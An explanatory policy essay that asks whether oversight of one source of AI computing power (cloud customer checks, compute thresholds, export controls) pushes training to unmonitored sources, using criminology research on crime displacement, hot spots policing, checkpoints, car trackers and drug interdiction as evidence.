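# Does monitoring one source of AI computing power push training to unmonitored ones?

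## What compute oversight watches, and what displacement means

Compute governance is the oversight of AI development through the computing power it needs: the chips, the data centres that house them and the cloud services that rent them out. Governments are interested in hardware because it is easier to find and count than the other ingredients of an AI system. Ansari (2026) gives the usual reasons in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Training needs buildings that draw a lot of power, so outsiders can detect it; sellers can refuse to supply advanced chips; and the number of arithmetic operations gives a rough measure of what a model can do. Many schemes check only one point, often the cloud companies. A common objection is that training will then move to sources of compute that nobody checks. Criminologists call this kind of movement displacement and have measured it for decades.

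### Where developers get computing power

Training a model means adjusting its numerical settings over and over until its outputs fit the training data. The usual unit for counting this work is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication. A US executive order of 2023, revoked in January 2025, set a reporting line at 10²⁶ of them. Nvidia's H100, a chip built for AI, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak and perhaps 40 percent of that in practice, so one chip would need almost 8,000 years to reach the line. Twenty-five thousand chips would need just under four months. (Analysts often convert other hardware into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power.)

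In the standard training method, each group of chips processes a different slice of the data, and all the groups must combine their results before continuing, so a slow connection leaves expensive hardware idle. Heim, Fist and colleagues wrote in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that large training runs needed chips in the same place, in data centres with tens of thousands of them. By Ansari's figures, the computing power behind leading systems has doubled about every six months.

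A developer can obtain all this through four channels. It can rent from a cloud provider, which bills by the chip-hour. It can own a cluster, as some of the leading AI companies do. It can pool hardware at several sites by linking the machines over a network. The team behind INTELLECT-1 trained the model over the internet, and according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), its machines exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes. Finally, a developer can use facilities abroad, either by building there or by remote access, which means using chips in another country over the internet without possessing them. The channels overlap, since a company that rents chips in another country uses two at once.

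Regulators have three main instruments, and each gives them a different view of these channels.

A compute threshold places duties on the developer of any model whose training used more than a set number of operations. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Developers report their own compute use, and Ansari found no independent technical way to check those reports in the EU, the US or the UK.

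A cloud customer check, similar to the know-your-customer (KYC) rules for banks, requires cloud providers to verify who is renting large amounts of computing power and sometimes to report it. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) propose basing the check on chip-hours. Providers already record these for billing and can convert them into a number of operations without opening a customer's code or data, but the records cover only the provider's own machines.

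Under chip export controls, officials license or refuse sales of chips above a performance limit to particular countries or buyers. Egan and Heim point out that once a chip has gone abroad, nobody can recall it or control what its owner does with it, whereas a cloud provider can cut a customer off at any time.

### The objection as an argument

People who favour oversight have raised the displacement worry themselves. Egan and Heim warn that if the United States acts alone it could push customers who value privacy towards "lower regulatory environments". Heim and colleagues go further and make the success of their scheme depend on many countries adopting it, because AI work might otherwise migrate to laxer ones. The reasoning behind both warnings has three premises:

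1. Motive: developers want to avoid oversight.
2. Capability: some unwatched channel can do the job.
3. Cost: moving to that channel costs less than complying.

If all of this is true, developers who mind being monitored will move their training to unmonitored computing power, and the regulator will have records only of those who don't mind.

The conclusion follows only if every premise holds. A developer without the motive stays where its contracts and software already are; Microsoft, a large cloud provider and AI developer, publicly asked for customer checks in 2023. A developer that wants to hide but cannot find 25,000 well-connected chips elsewhere has to comply or give up the training run. A developer with both the motive and the means will still not build a data centre to avoid a little paperwork. Egan and Heim expect the paperwork to be light, as companies hold most of the same information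 for their banks.

The cost premise needs care, though, because the burden of complying includes whatever happens after the government identifies the customer, as well as the form itself. The US Entity List, for example, names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive controlled American goods. If officials extend that restriction to cloud services, as Egan and Heim recommend, a listed firm could lose access altogether once identified, and almost any alternative would then be preferable. The displacement argument may therefore hold for such a firm but fail for nearly all other customers.

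So it is better to test the objection developer by developer than to accept or reject it whole. Doing so also sets an upper limit on how much computing power can move. Suppose developers with a motive to hide account for 30 percent of the computing power on the watched channel, and developers with a workable alternative account for 20 percent. Then at most 20 percent can move, and less if the two groups only partly overlap. Multiplying the shares would wrongly treat them as independent, because a developer with a strong reason to hide will also spend more on finding an alternative.

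*Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion* (Guerette 2009), a guide for American police, gives a similar list of factors from criminology: the offender's motivation, familiarity with other places and methods, and available opportunities. A casual shoplifter will not travel to a distant supermarket because the local one has improved its security, while a person stealing to pay for an addiction might well switch to something else. Guerette also expects displaced crime to turn up nearby and in a similar form, because unfamiliar places and techniques take effort and add risk. If the same is true of AI training, a developer who leaves one cloud provider would try another before trying to run a cluster. Guerette cautions that many of these propositions remain untested even for crime, and developers looking for a place to train are mostly not offenders.

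### Forms of displacement, and its opposite

Activity can move along several dimensions, and someone who looks along only one of them will undercount.

| What changes | In crime | In AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Place | A drug market moves to another street | A developer rents chips in a country without customer checks |
| Time | Burglars work on the nights without patrols | A developer finishes a run before a rule takes effect |
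| Method | Burglars use the front door after the city gates the back alley | A developer buys its own cluster, or splits a run into parts below the threshold |
| Target | Burglars turn from homes to businesses | A developer refines an existing model instead of training a new one |
| Actor | New dealers take over from those in prison | Another company trains the kind of model that the first one gave up |

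Splitting a run goes by the name of compute structuring, after the bank customers who break up deposits to stay under a reporting limit.

Guerette uses "displacement" only for changes in what the same offender does, and calls the arrival of new offenders "replacement". A regulator who traces the customers that left a cloud provider will miss newcomers who never signed up, but one who estimates the total amount of unmonitored training will include both groups. Since the regulator is concerned with the training, whoever does it, replacement should be counted whenever the rule caused it.

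Guerette calls displacement benign when the new activity does less harm than the old, as when robbers turn to petty theft, and malign when it does more. Avoiding a threshold by training a much smaller model is fairly benign, but moving the original run to a badly secured site, where thieves could copy the finished model, is malign.

Sometimes enforcement in one place reduces activity in untargeted places instead of pushing it there. *Crime Diffusion and Displacement* (Ratcliffe and Breen, 2011) traces the idea of this "diffusion of benefits" to the criminologists Clarke and Weisburd and describes two mechanisms. In deterrence, offenders overestimate how far a police operation reaches and fear arrest outside it. In discouragement, they decide that the crime has become too much trouble. Oversight of computing power could have a similar effect. Smaller providers might copy the checks of larger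 ones before any law required it, or owners of private clusters might start keeping records because they expect the rule to reach them next.

### Putting a number on it

The displacement rate, d, is the activity that reappears elsewhere because of a measure, divided by the activity that the measure removed from its target:

d = activity that reappears elsewhere ÷ activity removed

Net effect = activity removed × (1 − d)

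Guerette gives a hypothetical police operation that cuts crime in one area from 200 offences to 100, while offences in a neighbouring area rise from 100 to 150. The displacement rate, d, is 50 ÷ 100 = 0.5, and the net effect is 100 × (1 − 0.5) = 50 fewer offences. If offences in a second neighbouring area fall from 75 to 50, which is called diffusion, the combined increase outside the target area is 25, so d drops to 0.25 and the net effect rises to 75 fewer offences. A d of 1 means that all the prevented crime moved elsewhere, and a d above 1 means that the operation did more harm than good. A negative d means that diffusion outweighed displacement.

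This arithmetic takes for granted that every change is the measure's doing. Crime rises and falls for many other reasons, so Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention Activity*, devised the weighted displacement quotient (WDQ), which compares three areas. The target area, A, receives the measure. The buffer area, B, is where displaced crime would most likely go. The control area, C, is similar but out of reach of the measure, and it indicates what was happening to crime in general. With 0 for the period before and 1 for the period after, the formula is:

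WDQ = (B₁/C₁ − B₀/C₀) ÷ (A₁/C₁ − A₀/C₀)

Take some invented burglary counts from a city where burglary is rising. The control area goes from 400 to 500, the target area falls from 200 to 150, and the buffer area climbs from 100 to 140. Someone who looked only at the target and the buffer would say that police removed 50 burglaries, that 40 came back next door, and that d is 0.8. The quotient gives a very different answer:

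- Buffer: 140/500 − 100/400 = 0.28 − 0.25 = 0.03
- Target: 150/500 − 200/400 = 0.30 − 0.50 = −0.20
- WDQ = 0.03 ÷ −0.20 = −0.15

The difference comes from the control area, where burglary grew by a quarter. At that rate, without the operation, the target area would have had 250 burglaries and the buffer 125. The operation therefore prevented 100 burglaries in the target area, rather than 50, and only 15 of the 40 extra burglaries in the buffer exceed the general trend. Fifteen out of 100 is a displacement rate of 0.15, which is the quotient with its sign reversed. The two match in general, because multiplying the top and bottom of the formula by C₁ turns it into the change in the buffer beyond the general trend, divided by the change in the target beyond the general trend.

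A quotient between 0 and −1 means that displacement was smaller than the direct effect, and one below −1 means that the measure was worse than doing nothing. A positive quotient indicates diffusion, and one above 1 means that the diffusion was larger than the direct effect. These readings hold only if crime fell in the target area relative to the control, a condition Bowers and Johnson insist on because a measure that did not reduce crime cannot have displaced any.

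Whether a study detects displacement depends heavily on where the analyst draws the buffer. Guerette notes that a very large buffer will hide a small increase among the ordinary crime there, and a very small one may miss it. Ratcliffe and Breen add that a uniform ring on a map can include streets beyond a river or busy road, where displaced offenders would be unlikely to go. Guerette also concedes that some displacement is undetectable, because offenders have moved to a jurisdiction that shares no data or switched to a crime that victims seldom report.

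That last problem is normal for computing power. The buffer consists of the unwatched channels, which are unwatched because no one keeps a public count of the activity in them. A control is just as hard to find, because there are few developers at the largest scale, they all follow the same news, and a rule aimed at one channel changes the plans of firms in the others. Nobody is likely to calculate a trustworthy WDQ for a cloud customer check soon, but the measure is still useful as a list of the evidence needed to support a claim about displacement: a fall in the watched channel, a rise in another, and some idea of how both would have changed without the check.

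### Gaps and growth that the rule did not cause

A gap that existed before a rule took effect is often mistaken for displacement. Suppose developers do 60 percent of the training a regulator cares about on rented machines and 40 percent on their own. A check on cloud customers will miss the 40 percent on its first day, before any developer has moved its training. The remedy is a wider rule. Heim and colleagues propose counting companies that use large amounts of their own computing power as providers, so that no firm could escape the rule by labelling its use internal.

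Remote access is a trickier case, and it shows why anyone claiming displacement must specify which rule caused it. Egan and Heim observed that in 2023 US export controls left Chinese firms free to use restricted chips through the cloud. Proposed rules have sought to restrict this practice, according to Ansari. That use cannot be attributed to checks on cloud customers, because American providers had no duty to make any. It may well have been displacement from the export controls, if the firms would otherwise have bought the chips.

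Displacement can also be confused with growth that would have happened anyway. Ratcliffe and Breen quote Clarke's warning that analysts have sometimes wrongly blamed displacement for increases in crime "which might have occurred anyway". The danger is far greater with computing power because the background trend is so steep. Suppose the 40 percent on owned clusters is 40 units and doubles every six months. It will reach 160 units after a year with no rule at all. If a customer check also moves 6 units of training from the cloud to owned clusters, the total there will be 166. To detect those 6 units, an analyst has to know the 160 very precisely. A forecast that runs one month ahead of or behind the true trend will be off by 18 to 20 units, about three times the effect of the check.

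Measuring displacement means comparing what happened with what would have happened without the rule (the counterfactual), which no one can observe. A control group is the best substitute. Without one, analysts can look for a sudden change on the date a rule took effect, or for an unusual number of training runs just under a threshold. But displacement may not coincide with that date. Guerette warns that it may emerge gradually, so a short study can miss it, while in a longer one the background trend is more likely to obscure it. Developers can also act before the rule takes effect, since governments usually announce rules in advance.

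### Coverage

The net effect is the natural measure for police, who want less crime, but a regulator who monitors training usually does not want less training. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, separate three ways a government can use control over computing power: to make AI development more visible, to influence who gets the capacity, and to help enforce rules. Export controls are mainly about who gets the capacity, and displacement directly defeats that purpose because the buyer still gets the computing power. Displacement can also weaken cloud customer checks, which are primarily about visibility, by reducing their coverage, the share of the training a regulator wants to know about that passes through a monitored channel.

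In the earlier example, ignoring growth, developers run 60 units of training in the cloud and 40 on their own machines, so coverage is 60 percent. The customer check drives 6 units out of the cloud. Five move to owned clusters, and one is a project that its developer abandons. The displacement rate is 5 ÷ 6, or about 0.83, and by the police's measure the rule has achieved very little, a net reduction of 1 unit. But the regulator now has records on 54 of the remaining 99 units, and before the rule it had none. Coverage has fallen to just under 55 percent.

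A monitoring rule can therefore work fairly well even when the displacement rate is high. A high rate is also to be expected, because few companies will cancel an important model over a provider's request for registration documents. Whether the rule works depends on how much training leaves the watched channel in the first place. If all 6 units had reappeared elsewhere, no training would have stopped, and the regulator would have lost sight of only a tenth of what it could have seen.

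Some units of compute also matter more to oversight than others. Heim and colleagues want providers to keep records partly so that investigators can trace a harmful system back to the people who built it. Developers with the most reason to avoid such records are likely to be overrepresented among those who leave. A coverage figure based on chip-hours will not show this, because it falls by the same amount whether six units leave with a company guarding its trade secrets or with a group planning cyberattacks.

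## Police patrols, road checkpoints and car theft

Half of a city's crime can happen at a few corners, bars and blocks. Many police departments concentrate officers on these places, an approach criminologists call hot spots policing. Critics argue that offenders will just move around the corner. Researchers have tested this objection with experiments, because police can randomly choose which streets get extra patrols. A regulator could not easily do the same with cloud providers.

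### Crime in the streets around a hot spot

*Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) covers 65 studies containing 78 tests. Twenty-seven of the studies were randomised trials, and 51 took place in the United States. In 62 of the 78 tests, crime or disorder fell noticeably at the targeted places compared with similar places that had ordinary policing.

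Only 46 tests measured crime nearby. Researchers typically drew a catchment area of one or two blocks around each hot spot and each control place, then compared recorded crime before and after the intervention. Forty of the tests reported enough detail to be pooled. Braga and colleagues put displacement and diffusion on a single scale, where a positive number means crime fell in the surrounding streets and a negative number means it rose.

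The reviewers converted each result into a standardised effect size so that they could combine tests that counted different crimes over different periods. Where they had raw counts, they divided the change in crime at the treated places by the change at the control places, took the logarithm and multiplied it by √3/π (about 0.55). The average effect was 0.132 at the hot spots and 0.086 in the surrounding areas. Converted back, these averages mean roughly 21 percent less crime than expected at the hot spots and 14 percent less nearby. Calculating a displacement rate would also require the number of crimes in each area, but on these averages the rate would be negative because crime fell nearby too.

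Twenty-nine of the 40 tests leaned towards diffusion and 11 towards displacement. Only one of the 11 was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce a result so large. In that test, a trial of foot patrols in Philadelphia, violent street crime fell by 23 percent in the patrolled areas, and some of it moved, though less than the patrols prevented. In Jersey City, a crackdown cut activity by 45 percent at a prostitution site and 58 percent at a drug site, and crime also fell in the surrounding blocks. Arrested offenders confirmed in interviews with the researchers that they had not moved their business nearby.

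Other reviewers have reached broadly similar conclusions. Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *Spatial Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives*, found 44 eligible studies and could pool 16. Crime fell significantly in the targeted areas, any increases nearby were not significant, and diffusion was more likely than displacement. Guerette and Bowers (2009) examined 102 place-based interventions of many kinds and found signs of diffusion in about a quarter and of displacement in about another quarter. Reviewers who pooled 20 studies of measures covering areas larger than hot spots found a significant fall in crime in the targeted areas and no significant displacement or diffusion. These reviews probably draw on many of the same trials, so they should not count as four independent confirmations.

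Most of the evidence concerns crime moving to neighbouring streets, but a few teams looked further. Researchers in St. Louis found that offenders had not switched from gun assaults to other assaults, or to hours without patrols. In Washington, a researcher followed a group of repeat offenders and saw little sign of movement. But during an operation in Newark, robbery rose both in the surrounding blocks and in the hours when the extra officers were off duty, even though overall violence fell in both. Braga and colleagues accept that such studies can miss displaced crime, and quote the criminologists Barr and Pease, who wrote that "no research study, however massive, is likely to resolve the issue".

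The averages may also overstate how much crime the police prevent. The effect in the targeted places was 0.200 in journal articles but 0.060 in theses, reports and working papers, which suggests that weak results are less likely to appear in journals. It was also smaller in randomised trials (0.109) than in studies without randomisation (0.171). A statistical correction for missing studies lowers the overall effect from 0.132 to 0.103. The main finding still holds, but when the police prevent less crime, there is less to displace and any displacement is harder to detect.

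### The Bogotá trial

The largest experiment on the subject took place in Bogotá in 2016, after a new mayor promised to send more police and better city services to the worst streets. Blattman, Green and colleagues worked with the city to run the policy as a randomised trial, reported in *Place-based interventions at scale* (2019). The city and the police selected 1,919 street segments with moderate to high crime out of 136,984 (a segment is the stretch between two intersections). Lotteries then assigned 756 of them to intensive policing and 201 to municipal services such as street lighting and rubbish collection, with 75 receiving both.

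For eight months, patrols spent an average of 77 minutes a day on each selected street on top of the 92 minutes that control streets received. GPS devices showed that most patrols followed the plan. The city hired no new officers, so the added time came from other streets. Each patrol area had about 130 street segments, so the other streets lost only about a minute each.

When hundreds of treated streets lie in one city, many control streets are close enough for displaced crime to reach them, a problem that smaller trials can usually ignore. If thieves move from a treated street to a control street, a simple comparison of the two will make the patrols look more effective than they were. Before seeing the results, the researchers therefore divided the control streets into those within 250 metres of a treated street, those between 250 and 500 metres away, and those farther out. Crime was similar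 in the two outer groups, so the researchers combined them as the true controls. They could also track almost 78,000 streets outside the experiment that lay within 250 metres of an experimental one.

On the treated streets, policing reduced reported crime by about 0.1 offences per segment from an average of 0.74, or 13 percent. Services reduced it by 18 percent. Neither result was statistically significant. Together the two programmes prevented about 101 crimes on the streets they targeted, while crime on nearby streets rose by an estimated 914, for a net increase of 813, or 2 percent of all crime reported in the city. The increase came entirely from property crime:

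| Crimes reported citywide | Estimated net change over eight months | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All crime | +813 | −583 to +1,720 |
| Property crime | +990 | −167 to +1,769 |
| Violent crime | −177 | −786 to +250 |
| Homicides and sexual assaults | −60 | −159 to +43 |

A confidence interval gives the range of true effects that are reasonably compatible with the data, and all four intervals include zero. The evidence for a difference between property and violent crime is stronger. If the programmes had affected both equally, a gap this wide would appear by chance about 7 times in 100. Blattman and colleagues explain the difference by motive. A thief who sees a patrol still wants money and can steal on another street. Most killings in Bogotá arise from fights (81 percent in 2015, the mayor's office estimated), and a fight that a passing officer stops may never resume.

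J-PAL's *Improving Security through Concentrated Policing in Bogotá, Colombia*, a summary by a research network that promotes randomised trials, states that most crime appears to have shifted to nearby streets. The estimates are too uncertain to support that claim. They put displaced crimes at 914 and prevented crimes at 101, which would mean that every crime the city prevented led to about nine others. That is implausible, and the ratio is meaningless because neither figure is reliably different from zero. Bowers and Johnson insisted when they devised their quotient that a measure has to reduce crime before it can displace any. The estimate of displacement also depends on how the researchers model distance. When they counted the treated streets nearby instead of just noting whether there was one, the apparent displacement from policing disappeared.

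The trial does show that the programmes did not greatly reduce crime across the city. The final version of the paper, *Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2021), rules out a fall in total crime of more than 2 percent. Its spillover estimate is also hard to reconcile with the diffusion in the American studies. An earlier meta-analysis by Braga and others put the average improvement in surrounding areas at 0.104 standard deviations. In Bogotá, the 90 percent interval for spillovers from policing ran from an improvement of 0.110 to a deterioration of 0.124, which only just includes the American average. The Bogotá trial is therefore better evidence against widespread diffusion than for displacement.

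### Why small trials can miss displacement

The median hot spots study had fewer than 30 treated places, and most looked for displaced crime within about 100 to 150 metres. Such a study could easily miss even complete displacement. Suppose police prevent 100 crimes across 25 hot spots, and all 100 move to the surrounding streets. If each hot spot has 60 streets around it, with an average of two crimes each, crime on those streets rises from 3,000 to 3,100. A comparison of before and after, in treated and control areas, has a typical random error of about 110 crimes, so the researchers would probably report no significant displacement.

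Narrowing the catchment area to the ten closest streets around each hot spot reduces the random error to about 45 crimes. That helps if all the displaced crimes are on those streets. If offenders spread out evenly over the 60 streets, only about 17 of the 100 displaced crimes will fall inside the smaller area, and the researchers will again fail to detect the displacement.

Even the Bogotá trial was too small to show whether the prevented crimes moved to nearby streets. Intensive policing prevented an estimated 74 crimes on the treated streets, and the spillover zone contained 52,095 streets. If all 74 crimes had moved there, each nearby street would have gained an average of 0.0014 crimes. The trial estimated an increase of 0.017 crimes per street, twelve times as large, and the researchers could not distinguish even that from zero. They could have detected a large rise or fall in crime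 on nearby streets, but not the relocation of the 74 crimes that the patrols prevented.

Supporters of hot spots policing reply that pooling 40 tests removes much of the random error in each one. They add that low statistical power can explain why a study might find nothing, but not the significant fall in nearby crime in the pooled results. The reviewers who examined larger catchment areas found no displacement there either.

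Braga and colleagues also criticise the Bogotá trial itself. They argue that its treated and control streets were so close together that the patrols probably affected both, and that its crime categories mixed violent and property offences and left out burglary. The first problem is real, but the 250-metre rule was meant to solve it. The second criticism seems to concern an earlier version of the paper, because the 2019 version includes burglary and shoplifting in its updated police data.

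Blattman and colleagues doubt that the pooled studies are as precise as they appear. Of the 13 spillover estimates in the earlier meta-analysis, eight had p-values below 0.001. The Bogotá study covered many times more streets and never reached that level of certainty. Neighbouring places tend to have the same treatment and similar crime, and most of the small studies ignored this, which makes results look more certain than they are. The mistake can distort estimates in either direction. When the Bogotá team analysed their own data without correcting for this, displacement looked much larger and highly significant.

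The two bodies of evidence conflict less than the argument suggests. Officers on one corner may deter crime for about a block around it, while a determined thief walks five blocks further. Researchers who measure crime only near the corner would record just the first effect. The reviews give good reason to reject the claim that policing one place always pushes all of its crime elsewhere, but they provide much less evidence about offenders who have a lasting motive and somewhere else to go.

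### Fixed and rotating checkpoints

Bogotá's patrols returned to the same streets at least six times a day for eight months. The city did not publish the list of streets, but local thieves could have worked it out. In *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*, Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2019) tested how much this kind of predictability matters in a campaign against drink-driving in the Indian state of Rajasthan.

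The experiment covered 183 police stations in 11 districts, according to J-PAL's *Deterring Drunk Driving in India*. Some stations always set up their checkpoints at the best location, and others rotated them among three locations. The researchers randomised the intensity of the campaign separately, so that a difference between fixed and rotating checkpoints would not simply reflect more police work in one group.

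It was not obvious in advance whether fixed or moving checkpoints would work better, because that depends on how quickly drivers learn where the police are. A fixed checkpoint stands on the road where police expect to catch the most drunk drivers, and moving it means spending some nights on roads where they expect to catch fewer. The registered summary of *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* adds that if law-breakers are slow to notice enforcement, police can gain by concentrating on the best place until they do.

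Banerjee and colleagues describe that learning with a multi-armed bandit model, in which a gambler faces a row of slot machines and can discover which pays best only by playing them. Here the machines are roads, and a driver who meets the police on one road is less inclined to use it next time. If the checkpoint never moves, a few bad experiences or a friend's warning are enough for the driver to find a way home that avoids it. If it rotates, knowing where it was last week helps little, and the driver has to weigh the risk on every road.

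Rotating checkpoints reduced night-time accidents by 17 percent and night-time deaths by 25 percent. Fixed checkpoints had no significant effect on either. The researchers fitted their model to the data and found clear evidence that drivers learned about the checkpoints and changed their behaviour in response.

Blattman and colleagues cite the experiment as proof that drunk drivers just take other routes. It supports that reading but does not measure a displacement rate, and Braga and colleagues list it among the tests that did not measure displacement. A fixed checkpoint could fail because every drunk driver went around it, or partly because few of them feared it. Still, the experiment isolates the effect of unpredictability, which the hot spots trials leave mixed with other effects. Both groups of stations had checkpoints, and the stations whose checkpoints drivers could not predict had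 better results.

### A hidden car tracker, in two countries

LoJack is a small radio transmitter that installers hide in a car. When the owner reports a theft, the company switches it on remotely and follows the signal. The company reports that it finds 90 percent of stolen cars within 24 hours. The device carries no warning sticker, so a thief cannot tell whether a parked car has one. Its introduction in the United States and later in Mexico comes close to a natural experiment on visibility, because the same technology was secret in the United States and public knowledge in Mexico.

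Economists distinguish between precautions that offenders can see and those they can't. Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, point out that a barbed-wire fence or a deadbolt may push a burglar towards a neighbour who has neither. Thieves don't know which cars have a hidden tracker, so a tracker doesn't protect its owner's car in particular but makes stealing any car in the area riskier. Ayres and Levitt found that the arrival of LoJack, a hidden tracker, in American cities coincided with a sharp fall in car theft in the central city and a smaller fall in the rest of the state. Other kinds of crime did not change appreciably, so thieves do not seem to have switched to them in large numbers.

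Gonzalez-Navarro reports their estimate that fitting trackers to only 2 percent of cars was enough to reduce theft by 60 percent. Most of the benefit went to people who had not paid for a tracker, so each owner had too little reason to buy one.

In Mexico, the company that sold LoJack signed an exclusive contract with Ford. From 2001, Ford fitted the tracker free to every new car of certain models, starting with the Windstar minivan, but only in participating states. Four states were participating by 2002, including those with the country's two largest metropolitan areas. Ford's dealers advertised the programme heavily. The tracker was as well hidden as in America, but anyone who recognised a new Windstar in Mexico City knew that it had one.

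*Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2013) uses insurers' records of thefts from 1999 to 2004, which listed each stolen car's model, year and location. The study compares each group of cars with its own past, allowing for trends in each state. It could not simply use cars in other states as a control group, because thieves might have turned to them. The standard error in the last column measures the estimate's uncertainty. The true value will usually lie within about two standard errors of the estimate.

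| Cars | Thefts a year before the programme | Estimated change a year | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoJack models in LoJack states | 247 | −119 | 2 |
| LoJack models in other states | 42 | +22 | 5 |
| Other models in LoJack states | 3,873 | −298 | 236 |
| Other models in other states | 824 | +42 | 49 |

Thefts of the protected cars fell by 48 percent. Thefts of the same models in states without LoJack rose by 52 percent, from a much smaller base. There were 22 additional thefts in those states for every 119 prevented, a displacement rate of 0.18. Gonzalez-Navarro explains the pattern by the trade in stolen parts. A workshop that needs a Windstar door can't use one from another model, so when Windstars became risky to steal in one state, suppliers stole them in another. In states whose capitals were within 320 kilometres of a participating state's capital, thefts of LoJack models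 rose by 156 percent, while the increases farther away were not statistically significant.

The 0.18 figure covers only displacement to the same models in other states, where the small number of earlier thefts made a change easy to see. If all 119 prevented thefts had moved to other models in the LoJack states, thefts of those models would have risen by only 3 percent. The study's best estimate is that these thefts fell, but its standard error of 236 thefts is too large to rule out such a rise. Theft convictions in general rose by about 10 percent in the participating states, though the increase was not statistically significant. It might reflect either more arrests of car thieves or a switch to other kinds of stealing.

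What happened after the first year supports Ayres and Levitt's account of secrecy. Owners then had to pay about $100 a year to keep the service, and only 60 percent did, but thieves could not see who had renewed. The reduction in theft shrank only slightly, from 51 percent in the first year to 44 percent in the second, so drivers who let the service lapse kept most of the protection.

The two studies used different methods, and more than half of car thefts in Mexico happen at gunpoint, so visibility may not explain all of the difference in results. But it fits both, because American thieves had no safe cars to turn to within the covered area, while Mexican thieves knew which models were risky to steal and where.

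### From street crime to organisations that plan

A company preparing a large training run is more like the Mexican parts trade than a man in a bar fight, because it has a specific need that will remain after an obstacle appears. If Bogotá's split between property and violent crime is real, the reassuring averages from hot spots policing probably understate how readily such a company would move to unmonitored computing power, because those averages include many offences that people commit on impulse and readily abandon.

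Companies also know more about enforcement than thieves or drunk drivers do. Much of the diffusion around hot spots seems to occur because offenders overestimate how far the police operation extends. A developer's lawyers can read a customer-check rule and see exactly which providers it covers. A published rule is like Ford's advertising campaign or a fixed checkpoint in this respect. Any diffusion would therefore have to come from developers' judgements about future rules.

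Regulators could make some of their monitoring unpredictable, for instance by choosing at random which cloud accounts to examine closely. A customer who split a training run among several providers could then not be sure of escaping notice. But the police in Rajasthan could rotate their checkpoints because they had authority over all three roads. A regulator with authority over cloud providers alone could not inspect a developer's own cluster, however much it varied its checks. Random inspections would discourage a move to private clusters only if the law allowed inspectors into those too.

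The numerical results apply less well to AI computing than the mechanisms do. An average over tens of thousands of streets or thousands of thefts is fairly stable, but perhaps a dozen organisations might train models at the largest scale. Suppose a rule drives two equally large projects out of the cloud, and one developer builds a cluster while the other gives up. The displacement rate is 0.5, but it would have been 0 or 1 if either developer had chosen differently. Nobody can predict such a decision from the finding that 18 percent of prevented car thefts in Mexico moved to other states.

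Displacement of AI training would also be harder to detect than displacement of car theft, because it would happen more slowly. A thief can walk to another street the same evening, so an eight-month trial has a reasonable chance of catching the change. A developer that decides to replace rented chips with its own has to find a site, secure electricity and wait for hardware. A study of the first eight months of a cloud rule might find no displacement because the replacement data centre was still under construction.

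Money also matters, because a company that can pay for a training run at the largest scale can often pay for a second way of carrying it out. Many offenders in these studies were individuals, such as phone thieves, who couldn't pay for a way around a patrol. On the other hand, the police were trying to stop acts that were already crimes, so every offender had a reason to avoid them, while most cloud customers have no such reason to avoid monitoring. The policing evidence can therefore suggest how a determined minority of customers might behave, but not how large that minority is.

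## Drug interdiction in Latin America and the United States

Drug traffickers resemble a determined AI developer more closely than most street offenders do, because they run organisations with steady customers, plan ahead, and can pay for a second route. Governments have tried for decades to stop them by destroying crops, seizing shipments on the way to market (interdiction) and restricting the chemicals used to make synthetic drugs. Critics say these efforts produce a balloon effect, in which pressure in one place moves production or transport to another while demand and profits remain.

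The usual example is coca, the plant used to make cocaine. *Trafficking Networks and the Mexican Drug War* (Dell, 2015) cites descriptive evidence that eradication campaigns in Bolivia and Peru in the 1990s shifted cultivation to Colombia. When Colombia ran a large campaign in the 2000s, cultivation expanded again in Peru and Bolivia, and the total did not change. This would imply a displacement rate of 1 if demand for cocaine was constant. If demand was growing, eradication may have kept cultivation below the level it would otherwise have reached, and there is no comparable region to serve as a control.

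Coca growers are easy to replace because their crop accounts for so little of what users pay. *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices* (Caulkins and Reuter, 2010) reports that prices in source countries are only 1 to 2 percent of retail prices in developed countries. Even if eradication made the crop five times as expensive and dealers passed on the full increase, the street price would rise by only 4 to 8 percent. Traffickers can therefore afford to pay farmers in another country enough to start planting.

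### Close elections and new routes in Mexico

Police don't choose at random where to crack down on trafficking, so simply comparing places with and without crackdowns would mislead. Dell instead compared Mexican municipalities where mayoral candidates from the National Action Party (PAN) won or lost by less than five percentage points. PAN led the federal government's war on traffickers, and its mayors contributed to it. The results of these close elections were nearly random, and the two groups of municipalities had similar characteristics and similar trends in violence beforehand. Differences that appeared after the new mayors took office were therefore probably due to the crackdowns.

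The direct effect was a large rise in killings. Municipalities that narrowly elected a PAN mayor had 27 to 33 more drug-related homicides a year per 100,000 inhabitants than those where the PAN narrowly lost. More than 85 percent of drug-related violence was traffickers killing each other, and the increase was largest where the local organisation's territory bordered a rival's. Dell concludes that crackdowns weakened the incumbent organisations and rivals then tried to take over. Criminologists would call this replacement, since new offenders were competing for the same business.

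To find out whether drugs also moved, Dell had to predict where they would go:

1. The starting points were municipalities that grew opium poppies or cannabis or had major methamphetamine laboratories. The end points were border crossings and ports.
2. Each producer sent one unit of drugs along the shortest road to the United States.
3. When a PAN mayor took office after a close win, the model closed that municipality to traffickers and recalculated every route.
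4. Dell then checked whether police seized more drugs in municipalities that had gained a predicted route, compared with the same places at other times and with the rest of the state in the same month.

When a municipality gained a drug route, the chance of a seizure there in any month rose from 5.4 to 7 percent, and the chance of a drug-related homicide rose from 4.8 to 6.2 percent. Dell also reports an 18 percent increase in the value of seizures, but that figure is less reliable. It is based on the logarithm of the value seized each month, with a zero for months without seizures, which were the great majority. With so many zeros, the percentage depends on the currency, and the same data in pesos would give a larger increase.

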